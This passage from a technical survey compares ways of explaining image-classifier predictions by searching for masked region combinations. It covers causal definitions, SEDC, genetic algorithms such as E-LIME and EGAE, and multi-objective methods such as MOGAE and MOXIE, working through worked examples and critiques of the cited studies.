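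The theory of actual causality asks what caused a particular event, such as one forest fire, as opposed to what causes fires in general. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply Halpern's earlier definition of explanation to images. The definition is relative to a set K of contexts, which for an image classifier are different versions of the picture. A group of pixels with particular values explains an output, relative to K, if it meets four conditions:

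1. Giving the pixels those values produces the output in every version in K.
2. In every version where the pixels have those values and the output occurs, at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause. In the simplest case, an actual cause is a group of pixels that could change the output if their values changed, with no smaller group inside it that could do the same.
3. No smaller subset of the pixels meets the first two conditions.
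4. At least one version in K has both the pixel values and the output.

The first condition is about sufficiency and the second is about necessity. Chockler and Halpern prove that the second follows from the others if the pixels don't influence one another and some change to them would alter the output. For most image classifiers, a causal explanation is therefore a minimal sufficient set. The remaining question is which versions of the picture belong in K.

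The definition in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* uses only the fully masked version of the image, so an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label while the rest stays masked. A search for sufficient regions tests the same thing. A stricter definition puts every partly masked version in K, so the label must stay the same whatever else is visible. The sheep's head meets this definition because the probability never falls below 0.65 while the head is visible. The ladybug patch does not, since revealing 20 more pixels changes the label to newt.

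One picture can have several explanations under this definition. Chockler and Halpern compare this to an election with three voters in which a candidate needs only one vote. If all three vote for the candidate, each vote is an explanation of the win. Under an earlier version of the definition by Mothilal and colleagues, only the three votes together are an explanation, which Chockler and Halpern consider unintuitive. In a picture of a cat, a network might recognise the cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws. A genetic algorithm that returns one string reports one of these explanations without showing that others exist.

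The explanation can also be empty if the network gives the completely masked picture the same label as the original. For example, a network that classifies brain scans may well output "no tumour" for an all-black image. A search for the smallest combination sufficient for that label would then select no regions. Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only versions of the scan that vary the most suspicious areas. They also suggest using a net of pixels spaced more closely than the width of the smallest possible tumour, so that no tumour could fit between them.

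### SEDC and irreducible sets

SEDC (Search for Evidence Counterfactual) looks for decisive regions instead. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, adapted it from a method that finds the words behind a document's classification. It looks for what they call an irreducible set of regions, where hiding the whole set changes the class but hiding only part of it does not. An irreducible set is the same as a minimal decisive combination, so the sheep picture has two.

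SEDC first hides each region separately. If none of these changes the class, it takes the set that lowered the class score most and tries adding each remaining region to it. It repeats this until at least one set changes the class. For the sheep, the score in the first round is 0.55 without the head, 0.65 without the body, and 0.92 without the grass or the sky, so SEDC continues from the head. Hiding the grass or the sky as well lowers the score to 0.52, but hiding the body as well lowers it to 0.05, so SEDC returns the head and body after testing seven masked images.

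This procedure guarantees an irreducible set only for linear models. For neural networks, Vermeire and Martens suggest testing every subset of the result afterwards and keeping the smallest that changes the class. This makes the set irreducible, but a smaller set that changes the class may still exist among combinations of regions the search never tested.

Decisive regions are especially useful for explaining a network's mistakes. *Explainable image classification with evidence counterfactual* (Vermeire, Brughmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a beacon that a network classified as a missile. SEDC found clouds that resembled a missile's exhaust plume, and blurring them changed the classification to "beacon". The clouds alone may not have been enough to produce the "missile" classification. A variant, SEDC-T, lets the user specify the replacement class, so it can help explain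 why the network classified the image as a missile rather than a beacon in particular.

Sufficient and decisive combinations don't have to overlap. Kelly and Chockler prove that they must overlap in networks where showing more regions never loses the label. In such a network, hiding a combination that shares no region with a sufficient one leaves the sufficient one fully visible, so the label survives and the hidden combination isn't decisive. Image classifiers don't behave this way, as the ladybug example shows.

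### Combining sufficiency and necessity

A fitness can also reward both properties at once:

fitness(S) = α × f(S) + (1 − α) × (1 − f(U∖S))

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give both this formula and plain confidence in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. With α = 0.5, the sheep's head scores only 0.575, because the network can still make its prediction without it. The head and body together score 0.95, and the whole picture scores 0.94. The margin is narrow because the whole picture is usually sufficient and hiding it always leaves nothing, so the combined score still needs a limit on size. Gu and colleagues set that limit by fixing the number of regions in advance.

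The combined score requires two model evaluations per candidate, one for the selected regions and one for the rest. The usual guarantee for greedy search also does not apply to it. In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues use confidence alone, which requires only one evaluation per candidate.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure distances instead. Their first distance is between the network's output on the selected regions and its output on the whole picture. Their second is between its output on the remaining regions and its output when everything is hidden. They average the outputs over many possible fills, then minimise a weighted sum of the two distances under a cap on size:

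α × |f(U) − f(S)| + (1 − α) × |f(U∖S) − f(∅)|

Here ∅ is the empty combination. For the sheep's head and body, the distances are 0.05 and 0.03, so the sum is 0.04 when α is 0.5. Unlike the previous formula, this one penalises a combination for exceeding the original confidence, so it better matches the network's actual prediction. The size cap is essential, though, because both distances are zero for the whole picture.

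Bharti and colleagues prove that if the weighted sum equals ε, the first distance is at most ε/α and the second at most ε/(1 − α). A low total therefore guarantees both properties to some degree, but one of the guarantees becomes very weak when α is close to 0 or 1. With α = 0.9 and a total of 0.05, the second distance could be as large as 0.5.

### Different questions, different answers

The table shows the question behind each fitness and the regions that win for the sheep.

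| Fitness | Question | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| f(S) | What makes the network most confident? | Head and body |
| 1 − f(U∖S) | What leaves the least evidence when hidden? | Whole picture |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 for size | What is worth showing at a low price per region? | Head and body |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 for size | What is worth showing at a high price per region? | Head |
| Fewest regions that keep the label | What is enough? | Head |
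| Fewest regions whose removal changes the label | What can the network not do without? | Head and body |
| Combined score, α = 0.5 | What is both convincing alone and missed when hidden? | Head and body |

The row for a high size weight leaves out the empty combination, as MOGAE does.

The choice also greatly affects how much of an image is needed to explain the same prediction by a real network. Kelly and Chockler used the tool ReX, which approximates causal explanations, on three networks and three collections of photographs. On average, about 4% of the pixels were enough to keep the label, while a set that was sufficient, decisive and matched the original confidence needed about 53%. Some of this gap comes from the method, which adds pixels one by one until the confidence agrees to four decimal places.

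The meaning of the winning regions therefore depends on the fitness, and a user can't tell from the regions alone which fitness was used. Under the confidence score, a result showing the sheep's head and body means only that the network was most confident when it saw both. A user might wrongly conclude that the network needs both to recognise a sheep, when the head would have been enough.

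## Genetic algorithms with a single score

When each combination of regions has a single fitness value, a genetic algorithm can rank any two combinations and return the best one it has found. E-LIME runs the algorithm once per image, with f(S) as the fitness. EGAE runs it several times on different divisions of the same image, then combines the results by a vote on each pixel.

### One generation, step by step

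In this invented example, a network classifies a picture as "goat", and the picture has eight regions in two rows of four. The top row contains the left horn, a patch of sky, the right horn and more sky. The bottom row contains the shoulder, the face and two patches of grass. f(S) is 0.05 when nothing useful is visible. The face adds 0.45 and the shoulder adds 0.05. The two horns together add 0.35, but one horn alone adds nothing, perhaps because it could just as well be a branch. Sky and grass make no difference.

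E-LIME starts with 100 random strings, but four are enough to show the steps. The algorithm builds the masked image for each string, here with black fill, and uses the probability of "goat" as the string's fitness.

| String | Visible regions | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 10110000 | Both horns, sky | 0.40 |
| 00011100 | Sky, shoulder, face | 0.55 |
| 01000011 | Sky, grass | 0.05 |
| 11001000 | Left horn, sky, shoulder | 0.10 |

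The algorithm saves a copy of the fittest string, 00011100, and then selects parents in tournaments of two strings each. Suppose four tournaments select 10110000 twice and 00011100 twice, so the two weakest strings produce no offspring.

The first pair of parents is 10110000 and 00011100. Crossover swaps everything after their third digit, which produces 10111100 and 00010000. The second pair has the same parents, but crossover swaps everything after the second digit, which produces 10011100 and 00110000. Suppose mutation then flips the sixth digit of 00110000, which reveals the face.

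| Child | Origin | Visible regions | f(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10111100 | Cut after digit 3 | Both horns, sky, shoulder, face | 0.90 |
| 00010000 | Cut after digit 3 | Sky | 0.05 |
| 10011100 | Cut after digit 2 | Left horn, sky, shoulder, face | 0.55 |
| 00110100 | Cut after digit 2, then mutation | Right horn, sky, face | 0.50 |

In one generation, the average fitness has risen from 0.275 to 0.50 and the best from 0.55 to 0.90. The algorithm replaces its saved copy with 10111100 and repeats the steps with the four children as the new population.

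The new best string also shows a patch of sky (the fourth digit), which contributes nothing. Both parents showed it, so every child inherits it wherever the cut falls, and only mutation can remove it. Removing it doesn't raise f(S), so the sky may well remain in the final explanation.

### Selecting parents and keeping the best

Tournament size controls how quickly good strings spread through the population. The fittest string wins every tournament it enters. In a population of 100, it fills an average of about two of the next 100 parent places if each tournament draws two strings, and about five if each draws five. Larger tournaments speed up the search but leave fewer different strings to combine.

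A tournament depends only on which string is fitter, not by how much. A string with a probability of 0.999 beats one with 0.998 as surely as 0.9 beats 0.1, so tournaments keep pushing the probability toward 1 long after the label is secure. Wang and colleagues also mention roulette-wheel selection, which gives each string a chance of being selected in proportion to its fitness, so strings at 0.999 and 0.998 would have almost equal chances.

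Algorithms also differ in how they treat the best string. E-LIME saves a copy of it outside the population, then replaces the whole population with the children. This keeps the saved answer from getting worse, but the population can still get worse because crossover may break up the best string before it has left any good descendants. The usual alternative, elitism, copies the best string unchanged into the next generation so that it can keep producing children, but its descendants may fill the population before the search has tried much else.

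### When crossover helps and when it breaks things up

The two pairs of parents in the goat example were identical, so only the position of the cut made the difference. Cutting after the third digit kept the horns together and joined them to the face. Crossover is supposed to work this way, by combining two useful pieces that the search found separately. Cutting after the second digit split the horns between the two children, so neither child gained anything from them.

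In a string of n digits, a single random cut separates the regions at positions i and j with this probability:

|i − j| / (n − 1)

For the horns, at positions 1 and 3 of 8, the chance that a cut separates them is 2/7, or about 29%. This chance depends on how the algorithm numbers the regions, which has nothing to do with the network. Wang and colleagues number them from the top left of the picture to the bottom right. If 100 regions form a grid of roughly ten by ten, two regions side by side are one position apart, and a cut separates them about 1% of the time. Two regions one above the other are ten positions apart, so a cut separates them about 10% of the time. For an eye near the top and a paw seven rows below it, the chance is about 71%. This kind of crossover is therefore much more likely to keep a pair of eyes together than an animal's head and feet.

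Uniform crossover avoids this bias by choosing each digit at random from either parent. But it separates any two regions, even neighbours, half of the time. Suppose one parent has five regions in a row that matter only together. A single cut leaves the group intact about 96% of the time, while uniform crossover passes all five to the same child only one time in 16. Wang and colleagues mention both kinds of crossover but don't specify which E-LIME uses.

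Crossover can separate two regions without harm if the other parent also shows the missing one. In a random starting population, the other parent shows any given region about half the time. Later, when most strings descend from the same few ancestors, it almost always does. Crossover then rarely breaks useful combinations, but it also rarely creates new ones, so further progress depends mostly on mutation. Mutation rarely finds regions that count only together, such as the two horns, because revealing just one doesn't raise the score.

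### E-LIME

E-LIME applies these steps to photographs that SLIC has divided into 100 regions, with black as the fill. Wang and colleagues tried 20, 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions and chose 100 because it was the smallest number that separated the object from the background. The other settings are conventional:

- population: 100 strings
- length of the search: 50 generations
- crossover rate: 0.9
- mutation rate: 0.2

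At this crossover rate, the algorithm recombines about nine in ten pairs of parents and copies the rest. The mutation rate could apply to whole strings or to single digits. If it applied to digits, mutation would flip about 20 regions in every child and undo much of what selection had achieved, so the algorithm probably mutates one child in five.

Wang and colleagues chose four photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set: a Samoyed, a Persian cat, a bald eagle and a tiger shark. They explained the predictions of three convolutional networks with different designs, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, and ran the search 30 times for each combination of network and photograph. Each run took less than a minute. The table shows the probability for the full photograph, followed by the average probability for the best masked image across the 30 runs.

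| Photograph | ResNet | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | 0.9574 → 0.9988 | 0.9196 → 0.9832 | 0.5186 → 0.9945 |
| Persian cat | 0.9793 → 0.9981 | 0.9937 → 0.9994 | 0.9914 → 0.9998 |
| Bald eagle | 0.9851 → 0.9999 | 0.9956 → 0.99998 | 0.9573 → 0.99998 |
| Tiger shark | 0.8876 → 0.9775 | 0.7970 → 0.9735 | 0.9377 → 0.9800 |

These figures come from the paper's results tables, which its text sometimes contradicts. For ResNet, the text gives gains of 13.44 percentage points for the Samoyed and 2.86 for the tiger shark, while the tables give 4.14 and 8.99. The tables also contain an error. For MobileNet and the Persian cat, they list an average over the 30 runs (0.9998) that is higher than the best run (0.9996), which is impossible. These problems don't change the overall pattern, since the probability rose in all 12 cases.

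That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full photograph is one of the 2^100 combinations (the string of 100 ones), so the best combination can never score below it. The results therefore measure how well the search works rather than how good the explanations are.

The search doesn't always find the best combination it could. For the tiger shark with ResNet, the best of the 30 runs reached 0.9903, but the average was 0.9775, with a standard deviation of 0.0113, so a typical run ended with a clearly worse combination than the best run did. In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that the algorithm typically converges within 20 to 30 generations. Convergence only means that the population has stopped improving, which can happen at a mediocre combination.

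For the bald eagle, the standard deviation was at most 0.00004. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrow spread across their tables to E-LIME successfully extracting the informative features. But this spread is only in the probabilities. Two runs can both reach 0.999 with different strings, especially when many of the regions don't affect the fitness.

This makes it hard to compare the networks. For the Samoyed, ResNet's explanation shows both ears, DenseNet's shows the right ear, the eyes and the nose, and MobileNet's shows the left ear and the nose. The three networks may rely on different parts of the dog, but Wang and colleagues show only one masked image per network, so the choice of ear could also vary from run to run. The explanations for the eagle and the shark are more convincing because they are similar across networks. All three show the eagle's head and hooked beak and leave out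 most of the rock, and all three show the shark's fins and tail.

The revision also adds a test on a vision transformer, using the Samoyed and the Persian cat. The transformer's explanation for the Samoyed shows the ears but hides the eyes and nose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer doesn't rely on the eyes and nose. That conclusion is too strong because, as with the tench's fin, the other regions may have been enough for the prediction on their own. Hiding the ears and classifying the picture again would have tested this with a single model evaluation.

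Wang and colleagues published explanations for 100 more images online. They acknowledge that they do not propose a quantitative measure of faithfulness or stability, so their case for the explanations depends on whether the selected regions look sensible.

### EGAE

E-LIME users still have to choose the number of regions, a choice that EGAE was designed to remove. *Ensemble-based genetic algorithm explainer with automized image segmentation* divides EGAE into three phases: setting how sparse the starting strings are, running several genetic algorithms, and combining their results.

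The sparsity of a string is its share of zeros. In the simplest version, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so almost every starting string of 100 digits leaves between 35 and 65 regions visible. Small combinations then appear only after many generations, if at all. Starting with more zeros helps the search find them sooner. But with too many zeros, nearly every masked image gets a probability close to zero, and the scores differ too little to guide selection. EGAE uses a heuristic to set the sparsity before the search begins.

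EGAE then runs its genetic algorithms one after another on the same image, each with a different number of regions. The resulting strings differ in length, and the same position stands for a different patch in each string, so EGAE can't compare them digit by digit. Instead, it converts each winning string back into a masked image and compares the images pixel by pixel.

Let N be the number of results and R_i the image from the i-th genetic algorithm. P(x, R_i) is 1 if pixel x is visible in that image and 0 if it is hidden. Nematzadeh and colleagues give two voting rules:

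- Consensus shows pixel x if Σ P(x, R_i) = N.
- Majority shows pixel x if Σ P(x, R_i) ≥ N/2 + 1.

With six results, a pixel that is visible in four of them appears in the majority image but not in the consensus image. When N is odd, the majority rule is stricter than a usual majority. With five results, N/2 + 1 is 3.5, so a pixel needs four votes rather than three. With three results, it needs all three, which makes the majority image the same as the consensus image. Rounding N/2 down would give the usual majority, and for small N the two versions can produce noticeably different images.

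EGAE also discards results that disrupt the consensus, so N may be smaller than the number of genetic algorithms it ran. Nematzadeh and colleagues explain that this avoids unexpected results. Without such a rule, one failed run could blank out the whole consensus image. But a discarded run may have found a different combination that is equally good. Leaving it out makes the runs appear to agree more than they did, and EGAE does not warn the user.

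EGAE's first application was melanoma, a type of skin cancer. ITIS Software, the research institute behind EGAE, describes the work in *Khaos Group researchers participate in the creation of a tool*. The team collected photographs of spots, moles, freckles and other marks from free image banks and private medical databases. The classes included melanoma, nevus, keratosis and healthy moles. Oncologist Miguel Ángel Berciano and collaborators checked the classifier's answers and advised on which parts of each mark were relevant.

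The team also had clinicians outline the relevant area in each image, and measured EGAE's accuracy as the Euclidean distance between that outline and EGAE's explanation. This measures agreement with doctors rather than faithfulness to the classifier. If the classifier relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a faithful explanation would score badly.

ITIS Software reports that the classifier focused on characteristic areas of the skin marks when it was right and on less representative areas when it was wrong, but gives no figures for how often this happened. If this pattern holds generally, the explanations could help doctors decide which predictions to doubt.

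### What voting gains

Voting spares the user a choice and can also produce finer shapes than any single division of the image. Suppose one division has a region that covers a mole and some skin to its left, while another has a region that covers the mole and some skin to its right. If the search on each division selects that region, the consensus image keeps only the overlap, which is the mole.

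Voting also removes some of the regions that a single run keeps by chance. The table gives the chance that a pixel survives a vote among five independent results, if each result shows a useless pixel with probability 0.5 and an important pixel with probability 0.9.

| Votes required | Useless pixel | Important pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 59% |

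An ordinary majority of three votes out of five removes a pixel that is visible half of the time no more often than a single run does. Consensus, which requires all five votes, almost always removes it but also loses the important pixel about two times in five. Requiring four votes, as the written majority rule does for five results, looks like a sensible compromise. Real runs aren't independent, since they all search the same picture with the same network and fill. If the fill skews the network's output in the same way every time, all five results may contain the same error, and voting can't remove it.

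### What voting loses

The classifier scored every result that goes into the vote, but it never scored the image that comes out. Suppose a network recognises a goat from its face and any one other part. Four genetic algorithms return these combinations, all of which keep the label:

- face and horns
- face and ear
- face and beard
- face and horns

The face gets four votes, the horns two, and the ear and beard one each. A majority requires three, so both voting rules return the face alone, which isn't sufficient for this network. The voted explanation fails even though every run succeeded, because there were several good answers. If two runs had returned the ears and the other two the hooves, both voted images would have been completely black.

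The majority vote can also keep more regions than necessary. Suppose a network needs any three of a goat's four legs, and each of four runs leaves out a different leg. Every leg then gets three votes, so the majority image shows all four, although three would be enough. The consensus image shows none of the legs, because each is missing from one run.

Voting also makes it harder to remove unnecessary parts of the answer one at a time. A voted image consists of fragments of regions from several divisions, so it no longer matches any one string of zeros and ones, and the user first has to decide what counts as a part.

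EGAE could catch the worst failures by running each voted image through the classifier once. If the label stays the same, the voted image is sufficient. Otherwise, the program can use the best single result, which the classifier has already evaluated. This would take two extra model evaluations, one for each voting rule, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run several genetic algorithms.

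## Genetic algorithms that trade size against confidence

Multi-objective genetic algorithms score size and confidence separately, so the user can see the results before deciding how much size to trade for confidence. The Pareto front they return shows how much confidence larger combinations of regions add.

### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose a network classifies a picture as "heron", and the picture has ten regions. The table shows six candidate combinations with invented probabilities.

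| Candidate | Visible regions | Number | f(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beak | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | Beak, head | 2 | 0.52 |
| C | Beak, head, neck | 3 | 0.90 |
| D | Beak, head, neck, body, wing, legs | 6 | 0.96 |
| E | Head, neck, body, reeds | 4 | 0.70 |
| F | Neck, body, wing, water, reeds, bank, sky | 7 | 0.60 |

B is the smallest candidate certain to keep the label, because a probability above 0.5 always ranks first. But no choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum. A and C have two regions on average, the same as B, but their average probability is 0.55, compared with 0.52 for B. Their average score is therefore higher than B's, so at least one of them must score higher than B. This can happen whenever a later region adds more confidence than an earlier one, which is common when regions work together.

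Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, reject weighting size against confidence because any choice of weights would fix the trade-off in advance. Nematzadeh and colleagues give other, less convincing reasons for MOGAE's two objectives. They point out that methods such as weighted sums can return different solutions in different runs, but MOGAE can too. They also report no relationship between the number of visible regions and the network's confidence. If size had no bearing on confidence, there would be little to trade off, since a small combination of regions could produce as much confidence as any large one.

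Some experimental support comes from robustness testing. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search for inputs that damage a model's performance while staying faithful to the original input. When the search pursued only damage, it scored between 0.185 and 0.384 for recovering the Pareto front, as much as 0.545 below the full method. When it pursued only faithfulness, its score stayed within 0.085 of the full method's. Leaving out an objective can therefore change the score a lot or very little, depending on which one is left out.

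### NSGA-II step by step

Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II) in 2002. It breeds strings by crossover and mutation, as a single-score algorithm does, but ranks them differently.

The ranking starts from dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates E because it has fewer regions and a higher probability. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has fewer regions but B has a higher probability.

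NSGA-II then sorts the population into fronts by counting how many others dominate each candidate. No candidate dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first front. Only C dominates E, while C, D and E all dominate F. Setting the first front aside lowers E's count to zero and F's to one, so E forms the second front. Setting E aside leaves F as the third.

Within a front, the algorithm prefers candidates whose scores are far from those of their neighbours. It arranges the members by size and gives each member i a crowding distance:

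d(i) = (size(i+1) − size(i−1)) / (largest size − smallest size) + |f(i+1) − f(i−1)| / (highest f − lowest f)

The two members at the ends have a neighbour on only one side, so NSGA-II sets their distance to infinity. For the other two members of the heron's first front, the distances are:

- B: (3 − 1)/5 + (0.90 − 0.20)/0.76 = 1.32
- C: (6 − 2)/5 + (0.96 − 0.52)/0.76 = 1.38

To choose parents, NSGA-II holds tournaments in which the candidate from the better front wins. If candidates are from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins. After breeding, the algorithm pools the parents with their children and fills the next population one front at a time. If a front doesn't fit, the members with the largest crowding distances get the remaining places. Suppose the six heron candidates are three parents and three children, so only three can survive. The first front has four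 members, and B drops out because its crowding distance is the smallest.

This is unfortunate because B is the smallest candidate sure to keep the label, while A survives with a probability of only 0.20. Crowding distance favors an even spread of scores, whether or not the candidates are useful as explanations. Larger populations make such losses less common. The program could also keep a separate list of every candidate that preserved the label, which would require no extra model evaluations.

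Another limitation is that the search can discard an explanation that is the same size as another but shows different regions. If the neck and wing together gave a probability of 0.51, B would dominate them, although they show an entirely different way to recognise the heron. Zhou and Hu see an advantage in evolutionary methods because a population can explore a range of explanations and the search can include a measure of diversity. However, crowding distance measures only the diversity of scores. To keep both heron explanations, the search would need to compare which regions the candidates show.

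### The method of Wang, Pei, Xue and Zhang

The group that developed E-LIME added the size of the explanation as a second objective in a paper in the 2024 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. According to Bin Wang's thesis, *Evolving Deep Neural Networks with Explanations for Image Classification*, the purpose was to reduce the effort people spend checking the regions in an explanation.

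The second objective corrects a weakness of E-LIME, which Wang and colleagues had built to maximise confidence alone. In the goat example, E-LIME scored the best string the same with or without the useless patch of sky. With two objectives, the string without the sky dominates the original because it has equal confidence and one region fewer. The algorithm will therefore favour the shorter string, provided the search finds it.

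The method shows the user only two members of the front, so that the user doesn't have to inspect them all. Two explanations are enough to tell whether a larger combination gives much higher confidence than a smaller one, but not where the confidence rises between them. A user who saw only A and D would learn that six regions of the heron give much higher confidence than one, but not that three are almost as good as six.

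### How MOGAE searches

Nematzadeh and colleagues developed MOGAE using photographs of citrus leaves. They adapted ResNet-50 to classify each leaf as healthy or as having one of three diseases (black spot, canker or greening). The adapted network classified 95% of 59 test images correctly.

MOGAE's preliminary search over five coarse regions comes first. Its winning combination becomes the "base image", which marks the general area that matters.

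SLIC then cuts the same leaf into 50 fine regions, or 100 in some experiments, and NSGA-II searches their combinations. It starts with 35 random strings, in which each region is visible with probability one half. It maximises two objectives: the size term from the preliminary search, now computed for the fine regions, and f(S). Each of the 100 iterations has three steps:

1. Crossover creates 32 children from parents chosen in two-string tournaments, swapping the parents' tails at a random cut.
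2. Mutation creates 14 more strings by copying random members of the population and flipping 10% of their digits.
3. NSGA-II ranks the 35 old strings and 46 new ones together and keeps the best 35.

This takes about 4,650 model evaluations per image.

The mutation step is poorly suited to finding small combinations of regions. With 50 regions, it always flips five digits. If a string shows five regions, five random flips reveal 4.5 new regions on average and hide only 0.5. Mutation also can't remove one useless region without flipping four other digits, so such a change has to come from crossover or from the special operators that MOGAE uses when progress stalls.

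### Adding or removing regions when progress stalls

To detect a stall, MOGAE compares the original confidence with the best confidence on the current front:

Θ = f(U) / (highest f(S) on the front)

If the network gives the full leaf a probability of 0.96 and the best candidate reaches 0.24, then Θ is 4. A value of 1 means that some candidate matches the original confidence. MOGAE counts how many iterations in a row Θ stays the same. When the count reaches ten, it replaces the usual mutation for one iteration and then starts counting again. The replacement depends on Θ and on a probability Ω, which starts at 0.5:

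- If Θ is above 3, MOGAE changes Ω to Ω + 0.2 × (1 − Ω). It then "densifies" the copied strings by revealing each hidden region with probability Ω.
- If Θ is 3 or less, MOGAE changes Ω to Ω − 0.2 × Ω. It then "sparsifies" the strings by hiding each visible region with probability Ω.

At the first stall, Ω rises to 0.6 if Θ is above 3 and falls to 0.4 otherwise. With Ω at 0.6, a string with 10 of 50 regions visible gains 24 more on average. With Ω at 0.4, a string with 20 visible regions loses 8 on average.

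Nematzadeh and colleagues write that the second rule raises the chance of hiding a region, but its formula lowers Ω, which is that chance. After three sparsifying steps in a row, Ω has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.26, so each step removes a smaller share of the regions than the one before. The formula would fit the description if the operator hid regions with probability 1 − Ω. Smaller cuts may still work well, since they are less likely to destroy a good combination of regions.

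Θ also does not depend on size, so MOGAE treats the search as stalled when the best confidence stops rising, even if the search is still finding smaller combinations. The threshold for switching from adding regions to removing them is low as well. If the original probability is 0.96, the best candidate only has to reach 0.32.

### What the ablation found

Nematzadeh and colleagues tested the adaptive mutation by running NSGA-II with and without it on one leaf from each class, divided into 100 regions. Without it, the best candidate's confidence was 6 times lower than the original for the greening leaf and 26 times lower for the healthy leaf. If the original probabilities were close to 1, the best candidates would have reached only about 0.17 and 0.04. With adaptive mutation, the best confidence was close to the original.

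Nematzadeh and colleagues conclude that adaptive mutation "almost guarantees" convergence. This claim is too strong for a comparison with a single run per image, and the comparison also doesn't account for size. The string of 100 ones shows the whole leaf, so its Θ is exactly 1. Adding that string to the starting population would have prevented both failures and required one model evaluation. Since densifying moves strings toward the full picture, some of the improvement may have come from showing more of the leaf. Plotting the number of regions at which each version reached its best confidence would settle this.

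Results may have differed so much between leaves because MOGAE paints hidden regions black. About half of each starting image is hidden. Black patches on a leaf could look like disease, making it hard to find a convincing "healthy" candidate. They could also look like black spot, the one class for which the search found very good candidates from the start. Classifying a healthy leaf with a few random patches blacked out would quickly test this idea.

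### From MOGAE's front to one explanation

MOGAE takes the front from the iteration with the lowest Θ and discards members that the network assigns to the wrong class. A vote among the remaining members determines which parts of the leaf to show. MOGAE then hides everything outside the base image and uses what is left as the explanation.

Voting works differently here than in EGAE because the members of a front differ in size by design, whereas EGAE combines results from separate searches with the same goal. If B, C and D vote on the heron, the beak and head get three votes each, the neck gets two, and the body, wing and legs get one each. An ordinary majority returns C, the middle-sized member. If the front had contained two more large members similar to D, the vote would have returned D's six regions. The size of the explanation depends on how many candidates happen to lie at each end of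 the front.

Repeated strings make this worse. In runs with 50 regions, Nematzadeh and colleagues saw the front grow to include all 35 members of the population, and they note that some may be duplicates. If all 35 are valid and 20 of them are copies of one string, the vote returns that string regardless of the other 15.

If the preliminary search missed an area the network needs, the last step deletes that area even when every member of the front includes it. The user also has to set the number of fine regions, although Nematzadeh and colleagues present MOGAE as removing that choice. The adaptive mutation changes how many regions are visible but does not change their boundaries.

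### A front from a skin image

MOXIE, which appeared in October 2026, returns the Pareto front itself. It divides medical images into about 100 regions and runs NSGA-II with 50 candidates for 50 generations. Each candidate gives every region a number between 0 and 1 instead of a binary digit, and a region is visible if its number exceeds 0.7, so a random starting candidate shows about 30% of the regions. MOXIE minimises both the share of regions kept and |f(S) − f(U)|, the distance from the original confidence. Unlike MOGAE, it therefore doesn't reward a candidate for making the network more confident than it was on the full picture.

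One example is an image of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, which the network classified correctly with a probability of 0.99. Chowdhury and Dubey show three members of its front:

| Share of regions kept | Probability of carcinoma |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 |
| 22% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 0.69 |

The smallest combination covers mainly the centre of the lesion. With seven classes, the winning class always has a probability of at least 1/7, or about 0.14, so the centre alone isn't enough to keep the label. The larger combinations include surrounding skin and parts of the image border, which suggests that the network's confidence depends on more than the lesion. They also leave out some regions that the smaller ones include, so a user couldn't have built them by adding regions in order from a fixed ranking.

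Chowdhury and Dubey measure a front by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the score chart that the front dominates, up to a reference point at the worst possible scores. The three combinations above have a hypervolume of about 0.48. LIME's single explanation of the same image kept 5% of the regions and gave a confidence that differed from the original by 0.992, so its hypervolume is 0.95 × 0.008, or less than 0.01. MOXIE had a higher average hypervolume than LIME on each of the 50 test images from both collections, with both methods using 2,500 model evaluations per run.

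The measure favours MOXIE, though, because it compares a whole front with a single LIME explanation, which Chowdhury and Dubey fixed at five regions. LIME ranks all the regions, so showing its top 10, 20 or 30 would also have produced a front. On the blood-cell images, MOXIE's front dominated LIME's explanation in only 27% to 39% of cases, depending on how the images were divided. In the other cases, LIME's explanation preserved confidence poorly but was small enough that nothing on MOXIE's front was better on both counts.

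Counting regions can also give a misleading measure of an explanation's size when the regions differ in area. Two of the four ways of dividing the images, Watershed and Felzenszwalb's method, seemed to give the most compact explanations, but in Chowdhury and Dubey's examples they kept fewer, larger regions that together covered more of the picture. Minimising the visible area instead of the number of regions would avoid this problem.

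### Choosing one explanation from a front

Someone who wants a single explanation still has to choose a member of the front. They can do so after the search, using the same conditions that can guide a single-score search. For the heron, B is the smallest member that keeps the label, and C is the smallest with a probability of at least 0.8.

Another option is the "knee", the part of the front where the trade-off changes sharply. Gupta, Pratihar and Deb (2025) prefer it in an engineering problem because, outside the knee, a small gain in one objective requires a large loss in the other. For the heron, the knee is C. Going from B to C adds one region and raises the probability by 0.38, while going from C to D adds three regions and raises it by only 0.06. But some fronts have no knee. In the skin image, each percentage point of extra regions raises the probability by about 0.026 between the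 first two combinations and by about 0.035 between the last two, so the gain is still growing at the end of the list.

One can also rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and choose the member closest to a hypothetical ideal candidate that combines the smallest size and the highest confidence found on the front. This again selects C. However, rescaling reintroduces a weighting between size and confidence, which depends on the most extreme members the run found.

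Merging the front into one picture is harder to justify, whether by voting, as MOGAE does, or by averaging, as Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues do. Agreement is informative if the members are alternatives of similar quality. When the members differ in size, though, a region may appear often because the network needs it or because the front contains many large combinations. It is safer to show a member that the network has actually classified, with its size and confidence.

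### Changing the picture instead of hiding parts of it

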